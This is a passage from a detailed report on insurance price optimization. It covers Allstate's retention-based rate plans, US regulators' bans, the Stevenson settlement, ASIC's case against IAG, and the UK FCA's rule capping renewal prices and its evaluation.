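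Lynch (2016), chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, wrote the main outside defence at Allstate's request. He argued that the plan maximized retention rather than profit, and that regulators could reject a filing if the overall profit was too high. He was right about the objective, but maximizing retention instead of profit doesn't help the customer who stays. A system that must collect a fixed total while losing as few customers as possible will charge more to those least likely to leave over a higher price. Hunter (2016), in *CFA's Hunter Reacts in Actuarial Battle*, replied for the Consumer Federation of America that factors designed to optimize retention are not based on risk.

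Allstate also had a cost argument for retention. In a simplified example, it showed Louisiana that raising renewals from 90% to 92% of its business would cut average expenses from 6.0% to 5.8% of premium, a saving of $2 on a $1,000 policy. The example assumed that a renewal costs the insurer much less than a new customer does, which gives little reason to charge loyal customers more.

Allstate did not persuade Maryland's regulator. Geoffrey Cabin, who wrote the denial letter, found that the company had failed to limit increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally".

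### What the table cannot prove

Allstate raised no specific objection to the statistics but called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect in Maryland. The figures are indeed projections of prices that nobody there paid. In ten other states, public records mentioned retention models in Allstate plans that regulators had allowed, but Allstate would not say whether those models worked the same way. Evidence of prices customers actually paid has to come from elsewhere, such as the California case covered in The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022).

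The table also doesn't show why the system picked out expensive policies, because it contains no retention scores. Consumer Reports inferred that Allstate expected people with cheap policies to shop around and people with expensive ones to stay. But the system could have loaded increases onto expensive policies even if their owners were no more loyal than anyone else. A 5% increase brings in $41 from the man paying $814 and $131 from the man paying $2,617. If each insures one car and both are equally likely to leave over the increase, the system can collect three times as much from the second man for the same chance of losing an insured car. Under either explanation, the extra increase has nothing to do with the risk of claims, but only the retention scores could show which is right.

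The benchmark also has a weakness, because the indicated premium is Allstate's own estimate. If the new loss model overstated a group's risk, this audit would count the resulting premium as fair. Checking for such an error requires claims records.

### The data that made the audit possible

The Markup and Consumer Reports went through hundreds of Allstate filings and found customer-level prices in only one, from Maryland. Maryland had them because its regulators asked for more information than Allstate first provided. In New Mexico, officials had approved a filing without review, as they normally do, and did not know whether it involved a retention model.

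Individual prices alone would not have been enough. Without the indicated premium, Allstate could have attributed the differences between the two 32-year-old men's bills and increases to risk. The Louisiana filing did compare indicated changes with proposed ones, but only as counts of customers and as averages for each parish, the state's equivalent of a county. The counts showed the split between small and large increases, but not which customers were on each side of it.

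The third requirement was public access. Maryland law at the time opened every filing and its supporting information to the public as soon as the insurer filed it, according to the version on Justia's *Maryland Insurance Section 11-307*. A 2016 bill in the Maryland General Assembly added an exception for any part of a rating model that the insurer identifies as proprietary, including formulas, algorithms, analyses and weights. Counsel Stack shows the exception in the current law. An insurer could argue that a table of customers' prices is one of these "analyses", though such a table is not obviously a rating model.

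Insurance Journal's *Big Data, AI and the Rate-Making Revolution Can Mean Intellectual Property Trouble* (2024) explains that disclosure rules vary widely in other states. New Hampshire forbids the release of proprietary predictive models submitted for rate review, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Title XXXVII*. In Tennessee, the insurer must claim that something is a trade secret, and the commissioner decides whether it is. Companies claim the protection freely. Allstate's list of retention variables was public in Maryland but confidential in Louisiana, and in Colorado the company marked even an invented example as a trade secret.

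Maryland's rejection was also hard to find, because the state's database listed the filing as "withdrawn" and did not include the denial letter. Sankin (2019), *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, shows that when a reporter for The Markup requested the letter, the agency replied that it did not have it. He wrote back with the letter's date and the names of people who had received it, and The Markup eventually got a copy. Other regulators had the same problem. In February 2015, nine months after the denial, Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the plan and listed Maryland among the states where Allstate had withdrawn it.

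Regulators now have a better way to learn from each other. The NAIC reviews pricing models for states that ask and adds its reports to a shared database. Only states that have signed an agreement can use the database, and NAIC (2025) does not list them.

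## Prohibiting price optimization under existing law

Maryland's rejection of Allstate's plan in May 2014 bound only Allstate. On October 31, the Maryland Insurance Administration applied the same reasoning to every property and casualty insurer in the state through a bulletin, a notice explaining how a regulator interprets the law. A regulator can issue a bulletin without a vote in the legislature, but the bulletin does not change the statute, so a court can reject the regulator's interpretation.

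Under this reading of the law, a price difference that depends on a customer's willingness to pay is unfair discrimination, because willingness to pay is neither an expected claim nor an expense. Some regulators didn't consider this a new rule. In *Price Optimization; Notice 2015-06* (2015), the Pennsylvania Insurance Department reminded insurers of a "longstanding prohibition".

Maryland gave the example of a model it had found that factored in whether a policyholder had ever complained, according to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026). A complaint suggested that the customer wouldn't accept an increase, so the insurer could charge that customer less than someone with the same risk who had never complained.

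Insurers had until January 1, 2015 to end the practice and file corrected rates. In Insurance Journal's *Maryland Insurers Using 'Price Optimization' Ordered to File Corrective Action Plan* (2014), the agency admitted that "we do not yet know the full extent of the practice". It had seen it mostly in car and home insurance and sometimes in commercial property. Without a starting figure, it would be hard to measure the bulletin's effect later.

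### How the ban spread

Ohio and California followed in February 2015. California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, sent more than 750 insurers a notice to stop using price optimization, Insurance Journal reported in *California Commissioner Tells Insurers to Cease Price Optimization* (2015). In March New York wrote to insurers to ask whether they used the practice and warned that it could be illegal. Florida banned it in May. In June Vermont told insurers to disclose in each personal insurance filing whether anything unrelated to risk helped set the final premium. In December Connecticut gave insurers 60 days to refile and threatened to discipline those that hid the practice, according to Insurance Journal.

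Counts of these states differ. The NAIC listed sixteen jurisdictions in November 2015, including New York, which had only asked questions, and Virginia, which had put its policy in a handbook. A few weeks later, Insurance Journal also listed sixteen, but it left out New York and Virginia and added Colorado and Connecticut. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) counted twenty commissioners who had issued bulletins or other guidance between 2014 and 2017. Consumer Reports (2020) counted about 18 states and the District of Columbia. The Insurance Journal column of February 2026 gives "at least" the same number, so the list of states seems to have changed little since 2020.

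The states also banned different things. Maryland defined price optimization as varying rates according to factors other than the risk of loss, which, read literally, would also cover differences in expenses. Ohio objected to the use of data about a particular policyholder. California's notice covered any method of accounting for an individual's or class's willingness to pay more than others. Including classes matters because an insurer can raise prices for loyal customers without scoring anyone individually, by giving a smaller discount to a group that rarely leaves.

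### What the NAIC would bar and allow

The NAIC tried to clarify this in its white paper, which its actuarial task force adopted on November 19, 2015 and its full membership adopted in April 2016. The paper lists six definitions of price optimization. The Casualty Actuarial Society defined it as adding models of customer demand to models of claims costs. The Consumer Federation defined it as setting premiums at the most a customer is willing to pay. Towers Watson, a consulting firm that sold pricing software, defined it as a systematic way of adjusting cost-based prices to meet business objectives, which could describe almost any pricing decision.

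The task force decided not to recommend a definition of price optimization, explaining that companies used the term for many activities, including retention models, profit maximization and analysis of competitors' prices. A broad definition would also have covered adjustments that regulators had allowed for decades, while insurers could have avoided a narrow one by changing the name or the method. The task force instead asked states to apply the existing standard to particular practices.

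| Practice | NAIC recommendation |
|---|---|
| Adjusting prices for price elasticity or propensity to shop | Bar |
| Adjusting an individual's price for retention | Bar |
| Adjusting prices for a customer's propensity to ask questions or complain | Bar |
| Choosing a rate between the current and indicated rates | Allow, for reasonable considerations that reflect expected claims and expenses |
| Choosing a rate outside that range | May allow, if the insurer discloses it and justifies it actuarially |
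| Capping or phasing in premium changes | Allow, after considering the duration, the limits and the effect on other customers |
| Using a very large number of rating classes | Allow, if the classes are cost-based and statistically reliable |

The permission for capping is sensible, since a corrected risk model can otherwise double someone's bill at once. Maine's superintendent had already said in August that the state's ban would not stop insurers from capping or phasing in changes "on a group basis", according to Insurance Journal's *Maine Issues Bulletin Prohibiting Use of Price Optimization* (2015). The NAIC described capping as usually short, with the customer paying the full approved premium after, for example, no more than three renewals. Regulators can therefore test a capping plan by checking whether it sets a date by which the customer reaches the approved price. The plan Allstate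 described to Colorado had no such date, which makes it hard to call a transition.

The list of barred practices includes retention adjustments "at an individual level", which suggests that adjusting a whole group's price may be acceptable. The item on price elasticity, however, has no such limit. Insurers had argued for this distinction, saying that critics were attacking individual price optimization, whereas American companies mostly used ratebook optimization, which changes the factors in an existing rating plan.

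An insurer can follow the white paper's main recommendation, that customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium, and still optimize prices. The paper defines a risk profile as the set of characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. Suppose claims data support a 20% discount for drivers with forty years' experience, but the insurer offers 12% because those drivers seldom leave. Drivers with that experience who are otherwise alike under the rating plan all pay the same premium, so the insurer has followed the recommendation, but each pays 10% more than the cost-based price (0.88 / 0.80 = 1.10).

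A regulator can catch this by comparing the discount the insurer chose with the discount its claims data indicate, and the NAIC suggested that states require insurers to disclose both. It also suggested checking the expected loss ratio, a customer's expected claims divided by the premium, across all customers. If expected claims are $500, the ratio is 73% at a premium of $685 and 66% at $760. When prices follow cost, most customers have similar ratios. If the ratios spread out under the proposed prices, the insurer may be moving prices away from cost, although a change in the mix of customers can have the same effect.

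The paper ends with questions for insurers, such as what the model maximizes or minimizes and within what limits, but each state had to decide whether to ask them.

### What regulators did with actual filings

Ten states allowed Allstate's retention models. According to Consumer Reports, Maryland, Georgia, Utah and Colorado rejected them, and Allstate withdrew its plan in Louisiana after officials there wouldn't let it use them.

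Georgia, Utah and Louisiana appear on neither list of states that had acted by the end of 2015. Existing rating law evidently let regulators refuse a retention model without first issuing a bulletin. They still had to recognize such a model, and a state that approves filings without asking about price optimization is unlikely to find it, even if a bulletin prohibits it.

Consumer groups kept pressing the remaining states. In December 2016, a year after the task force adopted the white paper, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Calls Insurance Commissioners' Attention to Unfair Price Optimization Practices* (2016) warned commissioners about Allstate's new approach to setting rates. The federation wrote again in 2018 to departments that had not issued bulletins. Consumer Reports made the same request in 2020 and also asked commissioners to investigate whether their residents were being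 overcharged. The request to investigate was the more useful one, and California had already started an investigation.

### Stevenson v. Allstate

California had unusually strong rules. Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, lets car insurers use only a limited set of rating factors and requires the state to approve their rates in advance. The state had approved Allstate's rating plan, effective August 6, 2012. According to Allstate's *Respondents Motion to Compel Discovery Against the California Department of Insurance*, the approval followed an agreement after which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog withdrew its petition in the case. In its 2015 notice, the state told insurers to stop optimizing prices and to remove any price optimization factors in their next filing. Allstate did not file a new plan in response.

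Andrea Stevenson, an Allstate customer for more than 25 years, sued the company in federal court that August, accusing it of charging more to customers who would tolerate higher prices and of hiding this from the regulator. Her lawyers had little direct evidence. Carlton Fields' *Still No Consensus On Price Optimization In Calif* (2016), a law firm's analysis written for insurers, found that the plaintiffs in this and three similar suits relied mainly on the LinkedIn profiles of current and former employees. The plaintiffs also cited a 2011 securities filing in which Allstate named price optimization as one of its goals.

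Allstate answered that the state had approved its rates and that courts generally don't reopen approved rates. In March 2016 the judge agreed that Stevenson was challenging the approved rates themselves. Two months earlier, in *Harris v. Farmers Insurance Exchange*, a California state court had read the same wording as an accusation that Farmers had charged more than its approved rate. Both courts nevertheless put their cases on hold so that the insurance commissioner, who had the technical expertise, could decide whether the insurer had used price elasticity.

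Both courts also let parts of the claims survive, holding that an insurer might have been unjustly enriched if it overcharged customers in this way. The judge in *Stevenson* added that Allstate's website could have misled people, because its list of eight factors that affected a quote omitted price elasticity.

Carlton Fields objected to the court's reasoning on two grounds. First, if Allstate had only changed the factors in an approved plan, Stevenson had paid what anyone else with her characteristics would have paid. Second, claims data support a range of values for any factor, so the court seemed to be condemning a price that cost could justify, because the insurer had chosen it for a bad reason. The first objection relies on the NAIC's narrow idea of a risk profile, and the example of the 12% discount shows why it doesn't settle whether customers paid too much. The second is harder to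 answer, because when a factor falls within the range the data support, an investigator needs evidence of why the insurer chose it, which usually means internal documents.

Obtaining them took years. Allstate said that it agreed with the department in July 2016 on what information to provide, and that communication then stalled in September. In April 2018 Jones ordered a public hearing on whether Allstate had used illegal price optimization and, if so, how, and with what effect on customers. Consumer Watchdog joined the case, and the experts' written testimony arrived in October 2021, more than five years after the judge asked for the commissioner's view.

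The testimony described a much simpler method than the Maryland algorithm. According to The Markup, Edward Cimini, a senior actuary at the department, examined internal documents and employees' depositions. He concluded that Allstate gave drivers with more than 39 years of experience, who were unlikely to shop around, smaller discounts than costs justified. Allan Schwartz, an actuary hired by Consumer Watchdog, found the same pattern in the discount for customers with several policies. He estimated the total overcharge from 2012 to 2021 at about $1.03 billion, according to the group's *Allstate Price Optimization*.

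Allstate denied that it had ever used price optimization in California. In terms close to the state's own definition, it said that it did not consider any individual's or class's willingness to pay more than others. It also noted that the department had approved the plan without raising these issues. That approval deserves some weight, but it doesn't show what Allstate intended, because an ordinary review doesn't include depositions. Cimini's evidence is stronger on this point than Schwartz's, since Consumer Watchdog was campaigning against the company. But neither expert's evidence was tested in public, as it would have been at the hearing.

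The department had scheduled that hearing for May 10, 2022. In late January the parties agreed to mediation instead, and on May 22, 2024 the federal court approved a $25 million settlement. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. It filed a new rating plan without price optimization and agreed not to use the practice again for private car insurance in California, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement* (2024), an account by one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

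The commissioner apparently never ruled on whether Allstate broke the law. Tycko & Zavareei describe the settlement as ending a dispute pending before both the court and the department, and they mention no decision by either. The referral was meant to produce a ruling, which would have clarified for every insurer in California whether giving a smaller discount to a loyal group counts as price optimization.

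More than 1.2 million policyholders shared the $25 million settlement, and Claim Depot's *Allstate California $25,000,000 Auto Rating Settlement* gives an estimated payment of $12.40 each. The settlement is about 2.4% of Schwartz's estimate, although the comparison is rough because his figure starts in 2012 and the settlement covers premiums from July 2016. The new rating plan may be worth more to these customers than the payment, because they had been overpaying by more than $100 million a year if Schwartz was even roughly right. Other Allstate customers may now pay more, since the company still has to cover its costs.

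The settlement covered only customers for whom Allstate had chosen a factor higher than both the current factor and the one its data indicated. If the current factor was 0.90, the indicated factor was 0.80 and Allstate chose 0.88, the customer got nothing, despite paying 10% more than the indicated price. This rule would have excluded all the Maryland customers who were owed reductions, because Allstate proposed to set their premiums between the current and indicated levels.

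Private lawsuits elsewhere have produced less. Stevenson's lawyers were part of a wave of litigation that included suits against Allstate in Washington state and, earlier, in California, but the plaintiffs soon dropped both. After The Markup published its Maryland analysis, customers sued Allstate in Texas, alleging that long-standing policyholders paid more than otherwise identical newer ones. That case was still open in 2022.

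### Suing over the promise instead

The website ruling in *Stevenson* suggested that loyalty pricing could also be challenged by showing that the insurer misled customers about it. The Australian regulator ASIC has taken this approach in its case against two IAG subsidiaries. According to ASIC (2023), the two companies renewed more than a million home insurance policies under the brands concerned over six years. They advertised loyalty discounts while using a model that gave larger premium increases to customers who were more likely to accept them.

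ASIC argues that by promising a loyalty discount, the companies told customers that they wouldn't use loyalty or willingness to renew in a way that could cancel the benefit. Suppose that a loyal customer's starting price rises from $1,000 to $1,100 because the model predicts a renewal, and the insurer then takes off 10%. The customer pays $990, which is $10 less than last year's starting price, but believes that loyalty saved them $110. ASIC can make this argument without a general rule that customers with equal risks must pay equal prices.

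To prove this, ASIC would have to trace the model's effect on premiums. It alleges that the model tended to rate long-standing customers as more likely to renew, and that this tended to give them larger percentage increases before the discount. In case the evidence falls short, ASIC also argues that the promises concerned future prices and so were misleading if the companies had no reasonable grounds for making them. The companies knew what the model was for, and on ASIC's account they never checked whether it offset the discounts. Under this argument, an insurer's ignorance of its own algorithm would be a reason to find it liable, whereas in an American rate review the same ignorance would mostly make the regulator's work harder.

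ASIC also alleges that the companies failed in their duty to provide financial services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". This claim extends slightly beyond the advertisements to the failure to tell customers how renewal prices worked and the failure to test the system.

Evidence has been hard to get here too. In late 2019, IAG set up an internal taskforce, which involved up to 300 people at its peak, to investigate whether its pricing systems applied advertised discounts properly. In 2020, an actuary wrote a technical report on the problems. ASIC wanted to use the report at trial, but in February 2026 a judge ruled that it was protected because IAG's lawyers had commissioned it so that they could give legal advice (Romero, 2026, *IAG defeats ASIC's bid to strip privilege from key pricing report*). An insurer can therefore study its own algorithm thoroughly and keep the results from the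 regulator if it does the work for its lawyers.

The judge has not yet ruled on whether loyalty pricing can breach a loyalty promise. Meanwhile, customers have brought a class action over two of the brands in the Supreme Court of Victoria. The *Consolidated Statement of Claim* (2025) covers people who renewed between May 2018 and May 2024.

The earlier case over the limit on premium reductions shows what this approach can achieve when the broken promise is easier to prove. One of the two companies had to pay a A$40 million penalty. Customers had missed more than A$35 million in discounts during the period the penalty covered, according to ASIC's *23-179MR IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023), and the company had repaid about A$60 million over a longer period. Those customers recovered far more of their alleged loss than Allstate's did in California. Their loss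 was also easier to calculate because the promised discount was a stated percentage, so nobody had to estimate a risk-based price.

Deception law is limited because an insurer can comply by promising less. A company that stops advertising loyalty discounts could keep the same renewal model and charge the same customers more, as long as it says nothing misleading about how it sets prices. American unfair discrimination law applies to the price itself, but only if a regulator can find the adjustment and show that cost doesn't explain it. The FCA later avoided both problems by comparing a renewal price with what the same insurer would charge a new customer.

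## Capping renewal prices at the new-customer price: the UK rule and its results

Since January 1, 2022, insurers in the United Kingdom may not offer home or motor customers a higher price to renew than they would offer them as new customers. The FCA made this rule after finding that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would together have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their risk.

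An examiner can check a renewal price by entering the customer's details as if the customer were new and comparing the two prices. The rule doesn't ban retention models. The FCA also decided against capping premium increases, so a renewal price can rise by 30% if an equivalent new customer would be charged at least the same price.

### Why one price helps loyal customers

In the earlier example of an optimizer, two customers each cost 400 a year to insure. The best price was 528 for the one who shopped around and 656 for the one who didn't. Suppose now, in pounds, that the first is a new customer comparing quotes and the second is up for renewal. If q(p) is the probability that the new customer buys at price p, and r(p) is the probability that the other renews, the insurer has to choose a single price that maximizes:

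expected profit = [q(p) + r(p)] × (p − c)

The best markup becomes:

p − c = −[q(p) + r(p)] / [q′(p) + r′(p)]

The new customer's sensitivity to price is now part of the denominator, so it limits the markup for both customers. The insurer's best single price is about £578. The loyal customer saves £78, the new customer pays £50 more, and the insurer's expected profit falls from £234 to £202. Tougher competition for new customers lowers the price further. The parameter b sets how sharply demand falls as the price rises. If the new customer's b is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the best single price drops to about £532.

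This protection depends on the insurer wanting new business. If it has ten renewing customers for every potential new one, its most profitable single price is about £649. At that price, it has only a 12% chance of winning each new customer, but it can charge renewing customers almost as much as before.

The FCA anticipated this problem and wrote separate rules for closed books, which are products that attract few or no new customers. A product usually counts as closed if new customers hold no more than 15% of its policies, or 7.5% once it has been on sale for five years. It does not count as closed if it sells more than 10,000 policies a year to new customers. For a closed product, the insurer must use the new-customer price of a similar product that it still sells. If it has no similar product, it must not systematically charge customers more for having stayed longer.

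### Preventing evasion

Much of the FCA's policy statement deals with the many ways insurers could have avoided a simple price comparison. The comparison must use the sales channel through which the customer first bought the policy, so an insurer can't justify a high online renewal price by pointing to what it charges people who telephone. It must also use current information about the customer's risk, including any showing that it has fallen.

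An insurer can't get around the rule by quoting new customers a high price and then giving some of it back. Cashback, shopping vouchers and free months count as reductions in the new-customer price, so renewing customers must get the benefit too. A toy or a chance to win back the premium doesn't count, because neither has a definite cash value. Neither arrangement fees nor the interest rate on instalments can be higher at renewal than for an equivalent new customer. The rule also covers extras sold with the policy, such as breakdown cover.

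Under the UK rule, insurers may phase in a price increase by charging renewing customers less than new ones for a few years, but they may not phase in a reduction by charging renewing customers more. Allstate's Maryland plan would have held back most of the reductions it owed to existing customers. A British insurer couldn't do that while offering new customers the lower price.

The rule applies when the insurer prepares the renewal notice, usually a month or more before the policy renews. If prices fall after that, the insurer can offer new customers a better deal than its renewing customers were quoted without breaching the rule.

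Three further measures support the price rule:

- **Automatic renewal:** insurers must let customers cancel it by at least the same methods they can use to buy a policy. Someone who bought online no longer has to phone. Health and pet insurance are exempt, because a customer whose policy lapsed by accident could lose cover for an existing illness.
- **Fair value:** insurers must check that their products offer fair value, meaning a reasonable relationship between price and quality. This duty covers nearly all general insurance.
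- **Monitoring:** insurers must send the FCA data on the prices that customers of different tenure pay. Until 2025, a senior manager also had to attest each year that the firm complied, or explain why they couldn't.

The price rule also covers firms in Gibraltar that sell to UK customers. These firms supply at least 20% of UK motor insurance.

### Prices before and after the rule

The FCA promised to evaluate the rule, and its economists published the results in July 2025 in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). They used about 19.5 million policy records, covering the start of 2019 to March 2024, from 16 insurers with about 80% of the home market and 13 with about 57% of the motor market. Each firm supplied data on roughly a tenth of its customers.

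| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, existing customers had been paying £95.38 more than new ones. The gap fell to £49.17, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers probably still gained, because their average price hardly changed during a period of high inflation. The average expected cost of claims per policy rose by 49%, although several insurers changed how they estimated it.

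In motor insurance, new customers had been paying £20.76 more than existing ones, and this gap grew to £109.19. The FCA counts the wider gap as a success because renewing drivers are, on average, much safer than new customers. Suppose claims cost £400 a year for a new customer and £320 for a renewing one. If both pay £440, the insurer makes £40 on the new customer and £120 on the renewing one. If it instead charges each of them £60 more than their claims cost, the new customer pays £460 and the renewing one £380, and the £80 gap reflects their difference in risk.

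This reasoning is sound, but a wider gap doesn't prove that insurers stopped overcharging loyal drivers. If safe drivers switch less often because renewing has become cheaper, new customers will be riskier and pay more. The early figures also include the pandemic lockdowns, when people drove less and insurers cut prices.

Margins are better evidence because they account for risk. Before 2022, insurers' average expected margins rose with each year that a customer stayed. Chan and colleagues found that afterwards, in both home and motor insurance, long-standing customers still produced higher margins on average, but the difference was much smaller.

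### Did the rule lower average prices?

An insurer could end price walking by raising prices for new customers without changing prices for existing ones. The FCA had instead predicted that stronger competition would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion in motor insurance.

This prediction was hard to test because the rule applied to every insurer at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues instead compared policies that had involved a lot of price walking with those that had involved little, expecting the rule to affect the first group more.

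They sorted policies into groupings with the same insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. Within each grouping, g, they estimated how quickly the margin had risen with tenure, the number of years a customer had stayed:

margin = π_g × tenure + effects of year, age, location and product

The margin is the price minus expected claims, as a share of the price. If π_g is 0.03, the margin rose by 3 percentage points for each extra year. They then estimated how prices changed after the rule:

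price = grouping effect + month effect + β × π_g × after

"After" is 1 for policies that started in 2022 or later and 0 for earlier ones. The grouping effect accounts for permanent differences between policies, and the month effect for inflation that affected them all equally. A negative β means prices rose less, or fell more, where price walking had been heavier.

For motor insurance, β was about −247. The economists multiplied it by the fall in average price walking after the rule, which their results imply was about 0.027. This gave an average saving of £6.63 per policy, with a 95% confidence interval of £0.68 to £12.59. Across 27.9 million policies, the central estimate is £185 million a year. The ten-year total, with future savings discounted, is about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion.

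The central figure is just under two-thirds of the FCA's forecast for motor insurance and a little over 1% of the average premium. It assumes that a saving estimated from the rule's first 27 months will last ten years.

The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) gives five versions of the estimate for all motor customers. All five point to lower prices, but only the main version is statistically significant. The result loses significance when the FCA keeps all the extreme prices, removes fewer of them, adds controls such as age and location, or uses a simpler measure of price walking. The main version's uncertainty range is also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each π_g as known although it is an estimate.

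A more serious problem is that the rule may also have changed prices for the comparison policies. Suppose an insurer leaves prices unchanged where it used to price walk and charges £10 more on its other policies. The method would show a £10 fall for the first group relative to the second, although nobody pays less. An insurer that never used price walking might also raise its prices once its rivals stop offering cheap first-year deals. The FCA acknowledges that it can't be fully confident the comparison prices were unaffected. But many insurers changed their pricing before the rule took effect, which would make the estimated saving too small.

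The two groups also differed in how their policies were sold. Comparison websites accounted for 42% of the policies with above-average price walking and only 5% of the others, most of which insurers sold directly. Prices in the two groups followed similar trends before 2022, which supports the comparison. But if prices on comparison websites and in direct sales diverged afterwards for reasons unrelated to the rule, the estimated effect of the rule could include that difference.

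One result in the annex is hard to reconcile with the FCA's explanation. If insurers stopped using renewals to subsidize cheap first-year policies, new-customer prices should have risen most where price walking had been heaviest. In motor insurance, the estimates suggest that new-customer prices rose less, or fell more, in those groupings (the coefficient is −614 for new customers and −320 for existing ones). Chan and colleagues warn that results for such subgroups are difficult to interpret, and they leave them out of the main report. Price rises on the comparison policies or different trends on comparison websites could produce this pattern.

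For home insurance, the economists found no significant effect on average prices. They suggest weaker competition may be one reason, since the ten largest insurers had about 80% of the home market, compared with 65% of the motor market. The effect may also have been too small for their method to detect, as the home estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with a modest rise or fall.

The evidence that price walking declined is therefore much stronger than the evidence that customers as a whole paid less. FCA staff carried out the evaluation and Luke Sibieta provided an academic peer review, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the analysis.

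### Quality and compliance costs

Lower prices would benefit customers less if insurers had also reduced cover. Chan and colleagues found no clear change in overall quality. Average claim payments were stable until 2023, when the figures became unreliable because many claims were still open. Home insurance limits generally rose, especially for long-standing customers. But motor insurers increased the compulsory excess, the part of each claim that the customer must pay.

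The FCA also checked whether insurers had removed features such as legal cover or windscreen cover from standard policies, and found little change. But its sample may have missed part of a trend towards cheaper policies with less cover. The comparison website Go.Compare reported that the number of these "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the rule began. A quarter of the insurers in the FCA's sample did not sell them up to 2024, and two others had introduced them before the rule.

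Payments also fell as a share of premiums between 2022 and 2023, from 64% to 56% in motor and from 50% to 45% in home insurance. The FCA attributes this to wider market conditions. Premiums were rising quickly at the time, so the fall isn't good evidence that insurers had become less generous with claims.

The rule's costs are also uncertain, because insurers could choose whether to report them. The six small firms that reported costs spent an average of £5.0 million each on one-off changes, more than double the FCA's forecast of £2.2 million. The five large firms spent an average of £6.3 million each, less than the forecast of £9.4 million. Continuing costs were higher than forecast for both groups, averaging £0.8 million a year per small firm and £1.2 million per large firm. Together, the eleven firms spent about £61 million on one-off changes and £10.5 million a year on continuing costs.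 These figures cover the whole package of measures, and firms with high costs may have been more willing to report them.

The FCA had also expected a reduction in unnecessary switching to save customers and firms at least £1 billion in time and money over ten years. The evaluation did not measure this saving, and the small changes it found in switching do not establish it. Newer customers became slightly more likely to leave and long-standing ones slightly less likely, as the FCA had predicted. The share of all customers leaving fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor.

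### Why loyal customers can still pay more

Existing home insurance customers still paid £49.17 more on average than new ones after the rule took effect, but this doesn't necessarily mean that insurers broke it. The rule caps a renewing customer's price at what an equivalent new customer would pay, and existing and new customers may, as groups, have different homes and cover.

Average margins can also rise with tenure without the insurer breaking the rule. Suppose an insurer earns £20 from each customer who chose it for its low price and £60 from each who chose it for another reason, such as a trusted brand. It charges each person the same at renewal as it would if they were new. If 80% of new customers are in the low-price group, the average margin on new business is £28. Price-sensitive customers leave sooner, so perhaps only 30% of customers who have stayed for five years are in that group.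 Their average margin is then £48, although nobody's price has gone up.

The FCA's economists accept this explanation, which shows how limited the rule is. An insurer may still charge some people more because it expects them to tolerate a higher price, if it does so from the first year. American regulators who bar pricing by willingness to pay would object to that too. British insurers must still comply with the fair-value requirement and equality law, but neither requires them to earn the same margin on every customer.

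In some groups of policies, margins still rose with tenure after the economists accounted for age, location and other characteristics. FCA supervisors investigated individual firms and concluded that most had acceptable explanations. The published evaluation doesn't describe those explanations in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

Supervisors also found that technical pricing errors were still common and often led to breaches. For example, an insurer's system might fail to use a customer's new details when calculating the renewal price. An error that makes a renewal too expensive breaches the rule, and the regulator can order repayment without having to establish whether the overcharge was deliberate or the result of neglect.

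### New brands, extras and credit

An insurer with several brands can still recreate part of the old pattern. Chan and colleagues describe a strategy called brand cycling. The insurer sets low prices at one brand to attract customers, then raises that brand's prices for new and existing customers alike. New sales fall, but many existing customers stay, while the insurer uses another brand to attract people who shop around. Each brand can comply with the rule because it charges new and renewing customers the same price.

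An insurer can do something similar with tiers. It renames its existing policy "Silver" and launches a cheaper "Bronze" policy with slightly less cover. Price-conscious shoppers buy Bronze, while existing customers stay on Silver at the old price. The new tier may simply give people a cheaper option when household costs are rising, so the number of new policies alone doesn't show whether insurers are evading the rule. The FCA says it has to judge each case separately.

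The closed-book rules limit brand cycling only once new sales are very low. A large brand that has been on sale for more than five years and gets 8% of its customers from new business each year still counts as open. A regulator could look for brand cycling by comparing each renewal price with the lowest price the same insurer offers for similar cover under any of its brands.

There is less sign that insurers moved their profits into extras. The economists' averages allow a rough check because they give both the price of the basic policy and the total price, which includes extras, fees and the cost of paying in instalments. These additions made up about 12% of the total in home insurance both before and after the rule. In motor insurance, their share fell slightly, from 10.6% to 9.9%. The average cost of instalment credit fell from £6.15 to £4.86 for home customers. For motor customers, it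 rose from £24.53 to £27.66, roughly in line with premiums. These averages could hide large increases for some people.

Instalment credit remains expensive. The consumer group Which? found average annual rates of 22% for motor insurance and 20% for home insurance (Kenning, 2024, *Which? sounds the alarm again on “eye-watering” motor and home insurance interest*). The price rule allows insurers to charge high rates as long as new and renewing customers get the same one.

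### Who lost from the change

People who switched insurers every year were the most likely to lose out, and the FCA expected some of them to pay more. It argued that their old prices were unsustainably low because loyal customers subsidized them. Average new-customer prices then rose by 26% in home insurance and 24% in motor, but inflation and changes in risk caused an unknown part of that increase.

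Younger drivers were probably more exposed than older ones to losing cheap deals. Before the rule, motor customers under 45 had stayed with their insurer for less than two years on average, while those aged 65 and over had stayed for more than four. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that people on low incomes would also lose cheap deals. However, low-income customers who lacked the time or confidence to shop around may have gained from the rule.

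Chan and colleagues did not investigate which groups gained or lost, saying that data limitations prevented them from identifying the groups. But the technical annex shows that the FCA collected each policyholder's date of birth and postcode. A further study could use these to compare age groups, and richer and poorer areas, even without data on individual incomes.

### Enforcement and weaker monitoring

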